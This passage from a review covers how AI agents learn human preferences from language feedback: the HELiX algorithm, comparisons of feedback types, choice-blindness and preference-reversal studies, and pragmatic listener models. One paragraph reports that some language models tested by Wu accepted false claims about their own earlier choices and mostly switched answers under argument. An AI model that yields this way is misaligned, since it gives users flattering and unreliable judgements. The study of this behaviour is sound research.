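Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here O is the feedback that η′ would produce, E is an average over that feedback, ℓ is the verifier's penalty, ℓ_min is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis receives, and r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. In words, if feedback on the earlier actions doesn't distinguish two hypotheses, both hypotheses assign nearly the same reward to a.

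The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which no action depends on the ones before it, at some tolerance of at least ε. It is small when a little feedback is enough to determine the reward of every other action. The name comes from the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that observe their rewards.

### From one thousand attempts to one

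Xu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mathematics problem whose solution has L steps, each chosen from S possibilities. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With S = 10 and L = 3, the problem resembles a combination lock with three dials of ten digits each.

Suppose a solution has three steps, with ten options for each. An agent that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If the feedback also identifies the first wrong step, the agent can work through one step at a time, trying up to ten options for each, for about 30 attempts. If the feedback corrects the first wrong step, each attempt fixes one step and the agent needs about three attempts. If the feedback shows the full solution, one attempt is enough.

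The last column of the table gives the information gain from the reply to the first attempt, for an agent that starts with all 1,000 solutions equally likely.

| Feedback on each attempt | Transfer eluder dimension, ignoring constants | With S = 10, L = 3 | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Which step goes wrong first | S × L | 30 | 0.52 |
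| The first wrong step, corrected | L | 3 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 | 10 |

"Wrong" carries almost no information here because the agent was already 99.9% sure that its first guess would be wrong. The advantage of richer feedback grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With six steps, an agent that receives only the reward may have to try a million combinations, while feedback that locates the first error reduces this to about 60 attempts.

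A remark like "move farther from the stove" gives more information than locating an error but less than correcting it, because it gives the feature and the direction but not the amount. If the digits on each dial stood for increasing distances, "too low" or "too high" would let the agent halve the remaining range with each attempt, and about ten attempts would be enough to open the lock.

Richer feedback usually takes more work, though. A person has to solve the problem to show the full solution, or check the steps one by one to find the first error. The transfer eluder dimension counts the agent's attempts but not the person's effort.

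### When words are no harder than rewards

The example might be a special case, so Xu and colleagues proved a general result about feedback from which the agent can recover the reward. They call such feedback discriminative. The condition is that for some constant C, every action a and every alternative hypothesis η′,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C × (E[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − ℓ_min(a))

where O is now the feedback that η would produce. If two hypotheses disagree about a reward, the verifier must therefore be able to tell them apart from the feedback.

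The theorem states that the transfer eluder dimension of discriminative feedback, with penalties multiplied by C, is never larger than the ordinary eluder dimension for the same rewards. Intuitively, if the words contain the reward, the agent can extract it and ignore the rest. The proof takes a sequence of actions in which feedback on the earlier ones never determines the reward of the next. For each action, two hypotheses fit the earlier feedback about equally well but disagree about the new reward. By the condition above, they must also nearly agree about the earlier rewards. The earlier rewards therefore don't determine the next one either, so the longest such sequence for an agent that sees only rewards is at least as long.

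The theorem compares words with a numerical reward, so it doesn't show that sentences are better than choices. Xu and colleagues classify comparisons between two options as not discriminative, because "B is better than A" doesn't reveal either option's reward. Much of what people say isn't discriminative either. "Farther from the stove" doesn't reveal how bad the trajectory was, and "go round the left side of the counter" may reveal the best action without revealing the reward of any other action.

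The transfer eluder dimension can be infinite when feedback names the best action but has no connection to the rewards, even though the agent only has to do as it is told. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the measure as a way to guarantee that a problem is learnable, and leave open how to measure the least effort a problem requires.

### HELiX

Xu and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It discards hypotheses that fit the feedback much worse than the best-fitting one. If some action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis. That action either earns the reward or produces feedback that helps rule the hypothesis out.

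They proved that over T steps its regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of distinct hypotheses. The bound on average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many steps, or four times as many if the verifier's penalty is a squared error.

In the practical version, a language model proposes several hypotheses and an action for each. The model then scores every action under every hypothesis, and HELiX applies its rule to the scores. The researchers tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on Battleship and Minesweeper, with a limit of 20 turns. They compared it with the same model reasoning from one hypothesis at a time. HELiX earned more hidden reward in both games, and it did worse without the rule that makes it take an action that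 all hypotheses agree on. With three hypotheses per turn, it used about four times as many tokens as the simpler method.

These results are better evidence for the algorithm than for language feedback. Every agent in the comparison received the same feedback, so the experiments don't show how much the words added over a reward alone. The games also generated the feedback, in messages such as "hit" or a map of revealed squares. Such messages are always true and always mean the same thing.

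### If the feedback comes from a person

A person's remark doesn't come with a verifier. In HELiX, the language model verifies hypotheses implicitly when it proposes ones that fit the feedback. Xu and colleagues checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of steps. They could check this because the true hypothesis in Battleship is a recorded arrangement of ships on a grid. Researchers can't run the same check on a remark like "farther from the stove", because they have no such record of what the person meant.

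Whether feedback is biased depends on both the speaker and the verifier. When the woman asks for more distance from the stove, a literal verifier would penalise the true hypothesis, "she dislikes dripping", and so rule it out. A verifier that allowed for the fact that people sometimes complain about distance when they mean drips would accept both this hypothesis and "she wants more distance from the stove". The feedback would then be unbiased but less informative, and the agent would learn more slowly because it would need another trajectory to separate the two. It could pass close to the stove without crossing the pan and see whether she complains.

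Xu and colleagues also analyzed biased verifiers. If the true hypothesis can have an average penalty up to Δ above the minimum, the bound on regret gains a term that grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate of order √Δ. The agent may therefore keep losing reward at every step, however much feedback it receives. Because of the square root, reducing Δ to a quarter of its value only halves the rate at which this term grows. Occasional mistakes don't cause this problem as long as they average out.

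The other assumptions are also hard to meet. If the agent's hypotheses cover only speed and distance, no remark about dripping can help it work out what the person wants. Comparisons have the same limit, but sentences have an advantage if the agent can add hypotheses as it goes, because it can learn from the word "dripping" what its hypotheses left out.

### Rankings depend on the options

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of wordless feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In machine teaching, a teacher who already knows the true reward function picks the evidence that will convey it best. Larian and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as a statement that one trajectory is at least as good as another. If the reward function is a weighted sum of features,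 each statement rules out some combinations of weights, and the best feedback leaves the smallest set of combinations.

With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights, because a demonstration implies that its trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set. The researchers proved that this holds in general, because comparisons can pair any two trajectories, while the other kinds of feedback can pair only certain ones. A correction, for example, pairs the robot's trajectory with an improved version from the same start. Comparisons would lose this advantage if the learner could only show pairs from the same start.

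How much a comparison reveals also depends on which trajectories are compared. In a simulated grid where touching lava was by far the worst outcome, randomly chosen emergency stops led to a better learned reward function than randomly chosen comparisons. Most stops happened just before the agent entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. A sentence such as "stay out of the lava" might help for the same reason. Taken literally, it implies no more than a choice between two trajectories that differ only in lava contact, but the learner doesn't have to find such a pair. This is a conjecture, because Larian and colleagues did not test sentences.

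Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, studied what happens when a learner combines several kinds of feedback. Their method fits one reward function to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and models separately how each kind arises. They scored the resulting behaviour on a scale where 0 is the performance of random actions and 100 is roughly the performance of an agent trained on the true reward.

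No single kind of feedback was best on every task. On a grid with a trap, comparisons alone scored 78 and demonstrations alone 47, but in a spacecraft landing task, comparisons scored 48 and demonstrations 116. A learner that used all four kinds scored 95 on the trap grid and 94 in the landing task, though it also had more feedback in total. When the researchers fixed the total amount, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the harder control tasks, but on the grids, using only one informative kind was often better.

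Combining feedback also protected the learner from some errors in its model of the person. On a grid with a cliff, when comparisons were noisier than the learner assumed, its score fell from 59 to 47 if it had only comparisons, and from 100 to 90 if it had all four kinds of feedback. Demonstrations were the exception. When they were noisier than assumed, the combined learner kept only 38% to 50% of its score on the two grids where Baur and colleagues report this in most detail. Misjudging all four kinds at once lowered the score about as much.

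Baur and colleagues simulated all of this feedback, and none of it was language. But a single sentence, like a single demonstration, carries a lot of information. A learner that treats each remark as a full 3 bits of evidence could be just as vulnerable when it misreads the speaker, even if it has plenty of accurate comparisons.

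## Whether the reasons people give match what they value

A learner can understand everything a person says and still learn the wrong objective, because people may be mistaken about their own reasons. Psychologists have found evidence of such mistakes since the 1970s. They have also found that people's choices depend on how they are asked to choose.

### Plausible reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone who explains a choice infers a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual one.

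In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no. In a version with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people also favoured items on the right.

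In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

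Onlookers often give the same explanations as the people themselves. In a third study, 152 students read an extract from a novel, and some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving the description out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same pattern of effects. This suggests that both groups relied on the same idea of what moves readers.

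Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also expect people to report accurately when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause. A hot stove is both, so "too close to the stove" is more likely to be accurate than an explanation of why one pair of stockings is better than another.

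### Wrong about the cause, right about the value

Nisbett and Wilson asked people what had caused their judgements, but a learner needs to know what people want. Suppose a shopper picks the rightmost pair of stockings because of its position and says it has the finest knit. Her critique of that pair is false, but it implies a description of what she values, "a fine knit is good", that may be true. A learner that relied on her choices would conclude that she likes things on the right, so here her choices are the less faithful evidence. Researchers can turn this bias into noise by randomising the positions, but only if they know about it.

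Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments shows how a stated reason can mislead. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and the students said these had made them like him less. But the accent was much the same in both versions, and most students who saw the warm one found it attractive. A learner that took the complaint literally would avoid accents when it should avoid coldness. Having students choose between a warm teacher with an accent and a cold teacher without one would reveal the mistake.

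The students had much the same difficulty as a learner trying to tell Maya's weights from Tom's, because the accent and the coldness always came together in the version they saw. People who already know which features tend to matter have an advantage over a learner, unless the real cause is one they would never suspect.

### Asking for reasons can change the judgement

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts (average correlation 0.11) than students who simply rated the jams (0.55). In a second study, 243 students rated college courses. Analysing reasons again moved their preferences away from expert opinion, and so did evaluating every attribute of every course, which resembles filling in a rubric.

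Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of fidelity to what people value, since a student who likes a jam that the experts disliked hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) measured satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks later than those who had not. Wilson and colleagues point out that a change in attitude alone is not evidence of harm, because the new attitude may be better informed. The lower satisfaction is better evidence, because the students were judging their choices by their own standards.

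For feedback on an agent, this suggests recording a person's choice before asking for the reason. Giving the reason then can't alter that choice, although it may influence later ones. This precaution isn't possible with comparative utterances, because someone who says "move farther from the stove" gives her judgement and names a feature in the same sentence. But she does so spontaneously, whereas the students in these studies analysed their feelings because a researcher told them to.

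### Reasons for choices nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's paper may be the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that they knew of no research programme that continued its work. Part of the difficulty was that the paper's evidence came from groups, so the position effect can show that many shoppers gave incomplete reasons but not that any particular shopper did.

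*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual errors in how people explain their choices. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted. Some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. The explanations for swapped and unswapped faces didn't differ in emotion, detail or certainty.

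The researchers called this choice blindness, and other groups have reproduced the low rate of immediate reports. In Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) found immediate reports for 16.9% of 160 swaps, but 75% of participants mentioned a problem at the time or when the experimenter asked afterwards. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018) counted immediate and later reports together and found that people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018) found a large gap between immediate and later reports.

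Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice the swap but don't say so. They ran the task on a computer, with colour photographs in one experiment and black-and-white faces in another. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

| What the experimenters swapped | Swaps reported at once | Swaps detected at any point |
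|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (2005) | 13% | at most 26% |
| Identification decisions (2018) | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs (2025) | 56% | 92% |
| Black-and-white faces (2025) | 60% | 72% |

With colour photographs, participants later picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly picked only 3% of the other pairs. Their pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they reported the swap. With faces, the original material, they picked out only 29% of the unreported swaps. They may have missed some of these swaps entirely, but people also remember unfamiliar faces badly, so they may have noticed a swap and then forgotten which faces it involved.

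Ten participants in the photograph experiment never reported a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. Such reasons would mislead a learner whether the speaker was fooled or merely cooperative. But cooperative speakers still know what they chose, so a better procedure could get them to reveal it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Giving people a clearly visible way to object to the displayed choice might also make them more likely to report one.

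People also notice more swaps when they know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. Someone who has cooked in the same kitchen for years may therefore give better reasons for her preferences about a robot arm near her stove than a crowd worker gives for choosing between two unfamiliar paragraphs.

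### Reasons attached to comparisons of AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the swap on the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of these comparisons, the page that asked for a written reason showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Workers reported that something was wrong in only 9% of the 200 reasons they wrote.

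Wu then had language models work out which answer each reason was about, and checked their classifications by hand.

| What the written reason referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the answer shown was not the one chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected answer on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

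One worker chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star." When the page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

People seem more aware of their choices in the table than the headline figure of 9% suggests. Grassi and colleagues counted a clear reference to the original choice as a report of the swap. If Wu had done the same, the rate could have been as high as 43.5%, much closer to the 56% and 60% in Grassi and colleagues' experiments. Among the 111 reasons that fitted one answer and raised no objection, 62% fitted the one the person had actually chosen. So these reasons carried some information about the choice, even though the writer had a misleading page in front of them.

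Wu treats the undetected swaps as evidence that preference labels are unstable. But ordinary annotation software records the choice before asking for a reason, and nobody swaps the answers, so 91% is not an error rate for labels. The study is more informative about the reasons people give. Over a third of the reasons were too vague to show what the writer liked ("Good response. I like it"), and a fifth justified whatever was on the screen. A developer who adds a box for reasons to a comparison task should expect some reasons of both kinds. Showing both answers while people write would at least let them check what they write.

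Wu tested 15 language models in place of workers, telling them, without any pressure, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. The models' earlier reasons were still in the conversation, and removing them made four of the 15 models much easier to mislead. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to accepting 51.7%. The written reasons helped some models keep track of their choices but didn't make them stand by those choices. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but argued that the other answer was much better, the median model switched in about 91% of cases.

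### Choices also depend on the question

If reasons are unreliable, it is tempting to trust choices instead. But psychologists have a similar case against choices. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average

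Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, almost three quarters of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the effect in 1979 but reproduced it with real payments.

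A reversal shows that at least one of the two answers doesn't reflect a stable preference, but it doesn't show which one. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found in 1990 that the main cause was people overpricing the long shot. This counts against stated prices more than against choices. It is also a reason for caution about measures of preference strength like Whitfill and Slocum's, in which annotators say how much they would pay for a better answer.

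Schilbach's (2020) economics lecture, *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work and another problem with stated prices. Dan Ariely and colleagues asked people whether they would buy various goods for a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits offered more. Nearly everyone still priced the better of two wines higher, so the researchers called the pattern "coherent arbitrariness". It suggests that people's rankings can be steady even when the amounts they name are not.

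But rankings can also change with the method. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road safety programmes. One would hold annual casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at $12 million. About two thirds of the people who chose between them picked the one with fewer casualties. This implies that they valued preventing a casualty at $614,000 or more, which is the extra $43 million divided by the difference of 70 casualties. In a matching task, other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally good. Fewer than one in ten gave a figure that implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

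The researchers propose that people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they match. People can justify a choice with a simple argument, such as "this one saves more lives", but to match they have to work out how much of one feature they would trade for another. If so, the weights in a person's reward function depend partly on the task.

The kitchen robot could face the same problem. If a person considers safety more important than speed, her choices between a fast trajectory near the stove and a slow one farther away may suggest a large weight on distance. If the learner instead asked how many extra seconds she would accept for another 10 centimetres of clearance, her answer might imply a smaller weight. Participants in the 1988 study did not judge robots, and in the matching task they gave numbers rather than spontaneous remarks. But the result shows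 that a learner can fit a person's choices well and still overstate how much she would give up for safety.

Wu draws on a theory from this literature that people partly construct their preferences when asked for them, much as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect some annotators do. If so, language feedback is no more direct a report of what people value than comparison feedback, though this gives little reason to doubt someone who says she doesn't want her sleeve to catch fire.

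### Asking which features matter

Researchers can use both kinds of evidence by letting people choose and then asking which features mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Andi Peng and colleagues (2024) added questions about individual features to ordinary comparisons. They developed one method for people who say which features are relevant to the reward and another for people who don't. In tests with images and text, the learner needed fewer comparisons to reach an accurate reward function than with choices alone. They also ran a behavioural experiment in which people expressed preferences about mushrooms in a foraging task.

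This approach needs a list of features that people can understand. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write one. They point out that people are good at ignoring irrelevant differences. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we might suppose that she wants small classes, but not that she wants a university near the start of the alphabet. A standard preference model lacks this background knowledge, but a language model can supply some of it in the form of plausible reasons.

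If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people often explain themselves with shared ideas about what usually matters, a language model trained on human writing should be able to produce similar explanations without asking anyone. The method begins by doing this:

1. Software picks 100 pairs of options, such as two films, including both similar and dissimilar pairs.
2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other.
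3. The model groups the reasons into themes and turns the main themes into named dimensions. Each has a low end and a high end, such as "Emotionally Neutral" and "Highly Emotional" for films.
4. The model judges many pairs of options on each dimension, for example by saying which film has more action. It sees each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep only the consistent judgements. A Bradley–Terry model turns these into a score for every option.
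5. The researchers connect each dimension to an encoder, a model that represents a text as a list of 4,096 numbers.

In the last step, they look for a direction v in the encoder's numbers that predicts the scores:

minimise Σ (s − v·φ)² + α‖v‖²

Here φ is the encoder's list of numbers for an option, s is the option's score on the dimension, and v·φ is the score predicted from the direction v. The second term penalizes large values in v. With these directions, the system can score a new option on every dimension without querying the language model again.

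The result is a short list of named features like those in the kitchen example. The ten features for moral dilemmas include moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and efficiency. The learner then estimates one weight per feature from a person's choices, instead of 4,096 weights.

### Correcting the learner's inferences

After a person chooses between two options, the system shows what it inferred from the choice, three sentences at a time, for the dimensions on which the options differ most. Examples are "You prioritize moral integrity" and "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, people affirm or remove each sentence. In the other, they can change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love".

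The system converts each answer into a number, with zero for a removed sentence, and averages the answers for each dimension. After rescaling, these averages form a set of target weights, w̄. The learner then chooses its weights w to minimise

−Σ log P(chosen over rejected) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the weights small, and the third draws them towards the person's edits. A larger μ gives the edits more influence.

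Suppose Maya chooses trajectory B, which is slower than A and farther from the stove. The learner proposes "You value slow movement" and "You value distance from the stove", and she removes the second sentence. If her edit sets the targets at 2 for slowness and 0 for distance, with μ = 1 and λ = 0, her choice then leads to weights of about 2.1 and 0.1. The edit distinguishes her from Tom, which no number of choices between A and B could do.

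For the same reason, these choices can't correct a mistaken edit. If Maya wrongly blamed the stove and removed the sentence about slowness, the learner would give her weights close to Tom's until it asked her about a pair such as C and D. An edit has the most influence where choices provide the least information, so a mistake there is the hardest to notice.

### What the edits added

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch right now. Everyone made 20 choices after five practice trials that taught them what the dimensions meant. The researchers measured the model's accuracy by fitting it to all but one of a person's choices and predicting the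 remaining one.

A third of the participants only made choices, and their results compare the ten named dimensions with ten random directions in the encoder's numbers. The other participants also edited sentences, and their results compare the named dimensions with and without the edits. They also saw a profile from each version of the model and said which described them better. Positive preference scores in the table mean they favoured the profile that used their edits.

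| Comparison | Dilemmas: change in accuracy (points) | Films: change in accuracy (points) | Dilemmas: profile preference | Films: profile preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Adding affirmed or removed sentences | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding sentences with adjusted strength | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

The drop of 0.7 points was not statistically significant, but all the other differences were.

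The largest gains came from dimensions that the language model had named before it knew anything about the participants. Random directions are a weak comparison, but the researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options vary most, which a standard statistical method finds without using any words. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas. On films the two sets predicted about equally well, so the words made the model easier to read but no more accurate.

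The edits helped less as the learner saw more choices. The gains in the table also depend on tuning. For each group of participants, the researchers picked μ and the other settings that had worked best for the remaining participants. With the settings used during the experiment, affirming or removing sentences added 1.8 points on dilemmas and adjusting their strength added 1.1. On films, the gains were 0.1 and 0.5. Only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant.

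Simulations with the same settings give a rough idea of how informative the edits could have been. Each simulated person cared about two or three of the ten dimensions and reported this correctly about 90% of the time. On dilemmas, their edits added 3.7 points with one method and 5.7 with the other. On films, they added 1.2 points with both. The real participants' edits added less in all four cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that people may systematically overstate or understate how much some dimensions matter to them. That would fit the older psychology research, but the simulations used only 50 people per condition, and real people also care about things outside the ten dimensions.

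Some of the gain may come from summarising people's choices in a slightly different way, rather than from their self-knowledge. The system derives each proposed sentence from the choice the person has just made, so someone who affirmed every sentence without reading it would still produce target weights that reflect her choices. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of thoughtful editing. Wu's results suggest that it matters, because many people accepted a page that misdescribed their choice.

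### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

Participants preferred the profiles that included their edits, even for films. The profiles they saw were made with the original settings, under which neither affirming nor removing sentences significantly improved predictions about films. Participants also rated the predictions of the model that used their edits higher than those of the model that didn't, in a test that favoured cases where the two models disagreed.

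The edited profile might describe tastes that 20 choices between films were too few to reveal. Or participants might have liked it because it repeated what they had just said about themselves. The second explanation is credible because people in the choice blindness studies readily defended positions that an experimenter attributed to them. This experiment can't show which explanation is right, because participants judged the profiles immediately after editing. Asking them again some weeks later, as in the poster study, would be a better test.

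The experiments give limited evidence about language feedback because people edited sentences that the system had proposed instead of writing their own. Editing saves people the effort of finding words, and the learner doesn't have to interpret free-form text. But it also confines people to ten dimensions that a language model thought of, so someone who picks films by their director couldn't say so. The method may also be harder to apply to chatbots. The 15 dimensions it found for chatbot answers captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and the researchers did not test those dimensions with participants.

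The other limitation is that the accuracy scores are measured against people's choices. If someone keeps choosing action films but changes "love" to "indifferent" because she thinks she watches too many, the experiment counts her edit as an error. The question about films made this kind of mismatch more likely because it asked what people would rather watch right now.

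## Inferring a person's values from instructions and descriptions

When people choose their own words, their choice is itself evidence of what they want. A woman directing a robot in her kitchen could say "go round the left side of the counter" or "keep away from hot things". Her choice depends on what she wants and what she expects the robot to do in response. A pragmatic listener is a learner that tries to infer why the speaker chose one sentence over the others available.

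The usual mathematical version is the Rational Speech Acts framework, or RSA, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed in 2012. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, write it as three formulas:

literal listener: P(w | u) ∝ ℒ(u, w)

speaker: P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × U(u, w))

pragmatic listener: P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w)

Here u is a sentence, w is a possible state of the world, and ∝ means that the values must be scaled to add up to 1. ℒ(u, w) is 1 if the sentence is true in that state and 0 if it is false. U is how useful the sentence is to the speaker, and β is how reliably she picks the most useful one. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability that the speaker would say u in state w (from the second line) by P(w), the probability of that state before she spoke. When the speaker has only two sentences to choose from, her formula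 is the Bradley–Terry model with sentences in place of trajectories.

Suppose Alice tells Bob "I ate some of the cookies", and Bob knows that there were three and that she ate at least one. "Some" is literally true whether she ate one, two or three, so a literal Bob gives each a probability of one third. In most RSA models, a sentence's usefulness, U, is the logarithm of the probability that a literal listener gives to the true state after hearing it. If Alice ate all three, that probability is 1 for "all" and one third for "some", so with β = 1 she would say "some" only 25% of the time. If she ate one or two, "some" is the only true option. Because she didn't say "all", a pragmatic Bob lowers the probability that she ate all three from 33% to 11%, or to 2% if β is 3.

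### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues used the same reasoning to infer reward functions. In their task, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's reward is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. A patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms, and a tourist picks one. The guide knows all the values, sees the first patch and says one sentence.

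An instruction names a mushroom to take. A literal listener takes that mushroom if it is available and otherwise picks one at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "spotted is worth +1". A literal listener accepts that value, treats every other feature as worth 0 on average, and tends to pick the mushroom that looks best given those values.

The guide in this model differs from Alice in wanting the tourist to do well, whatever the tourist ends up believing. The usefulness of a sentence is

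U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

where H is the horizon, the number of patches the tourist will visit after hearing the sentence. A horizon of 1 means that the guide supervises the tourist's only pick. A long horizon means that the tourist will mostly act alone.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. The formulas give these rewards for a literal listener:

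| Sentence | This patch | Average patch | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is best for a single patch because it identifies the right mushroom with no risk of a mistake. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and the tourist has to guess in the rest. By the fourth patch, it is worth telling the tourist about green, even though nothing in front of them is green.

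Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated all 84 possible patches. With a horizon of 1, instructions earned the highest possible average, 1.75 per pick. As the horizon grew, descriptions overtook them. Instructions did better relative to descriptions when patches held more mushrooms, because a single feature often isn't enough to identify the best of five or more.

An instruction such as "go round the left side of the counter" may be best for an agent under close supervision, but a description such as "keep away from hot things" is more useful for an agent that will work alone in other kitchens, even if it gives the agent less guidance on what to do now.

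### One instruction, two listeners

In a smaller version of the task, only two values are unknown. Spotted and green are each worth either +1 or −1, and every other feature is worth 0. The patch has a spotted red mushroom, a solid green one and a solid red one. The guide says "take the spotted red one".

A literal listener takes the spotted red mushroom and learns nothing about either feature. If the next patch has none, the listener picks at random, even if there is a spotted blue one.

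A pragmatic listener considers how likely the guide is to give this instruction under each combination of values. The results below assume β = 3 and a guide who cares only about this patch.

| Spotted | Green | Probability of this instruction | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.49 | 25% | 33% |
| +1 | −1 | 0.95 | 25% | 64% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.002 | 25% | 0.2% |
| −1 | −1 | 0.05 | 25% | 3% |

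The listener is now 97% sure that spotted is good and will pick the spotted blue mushroom in the next patch. The probability that green is good has fallen from 50% to 33%, because a guide who liked both features would have named the green mushroom about half the time.

The calculation would be the same if the guide had silently pointed at the mushroom. Interpreted this way, an instruction is a choice among the options present. Like comparison feedback, it can't show how much the person values each of two features that always occur together, but a description can do so in one sentence.

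### What the guides said

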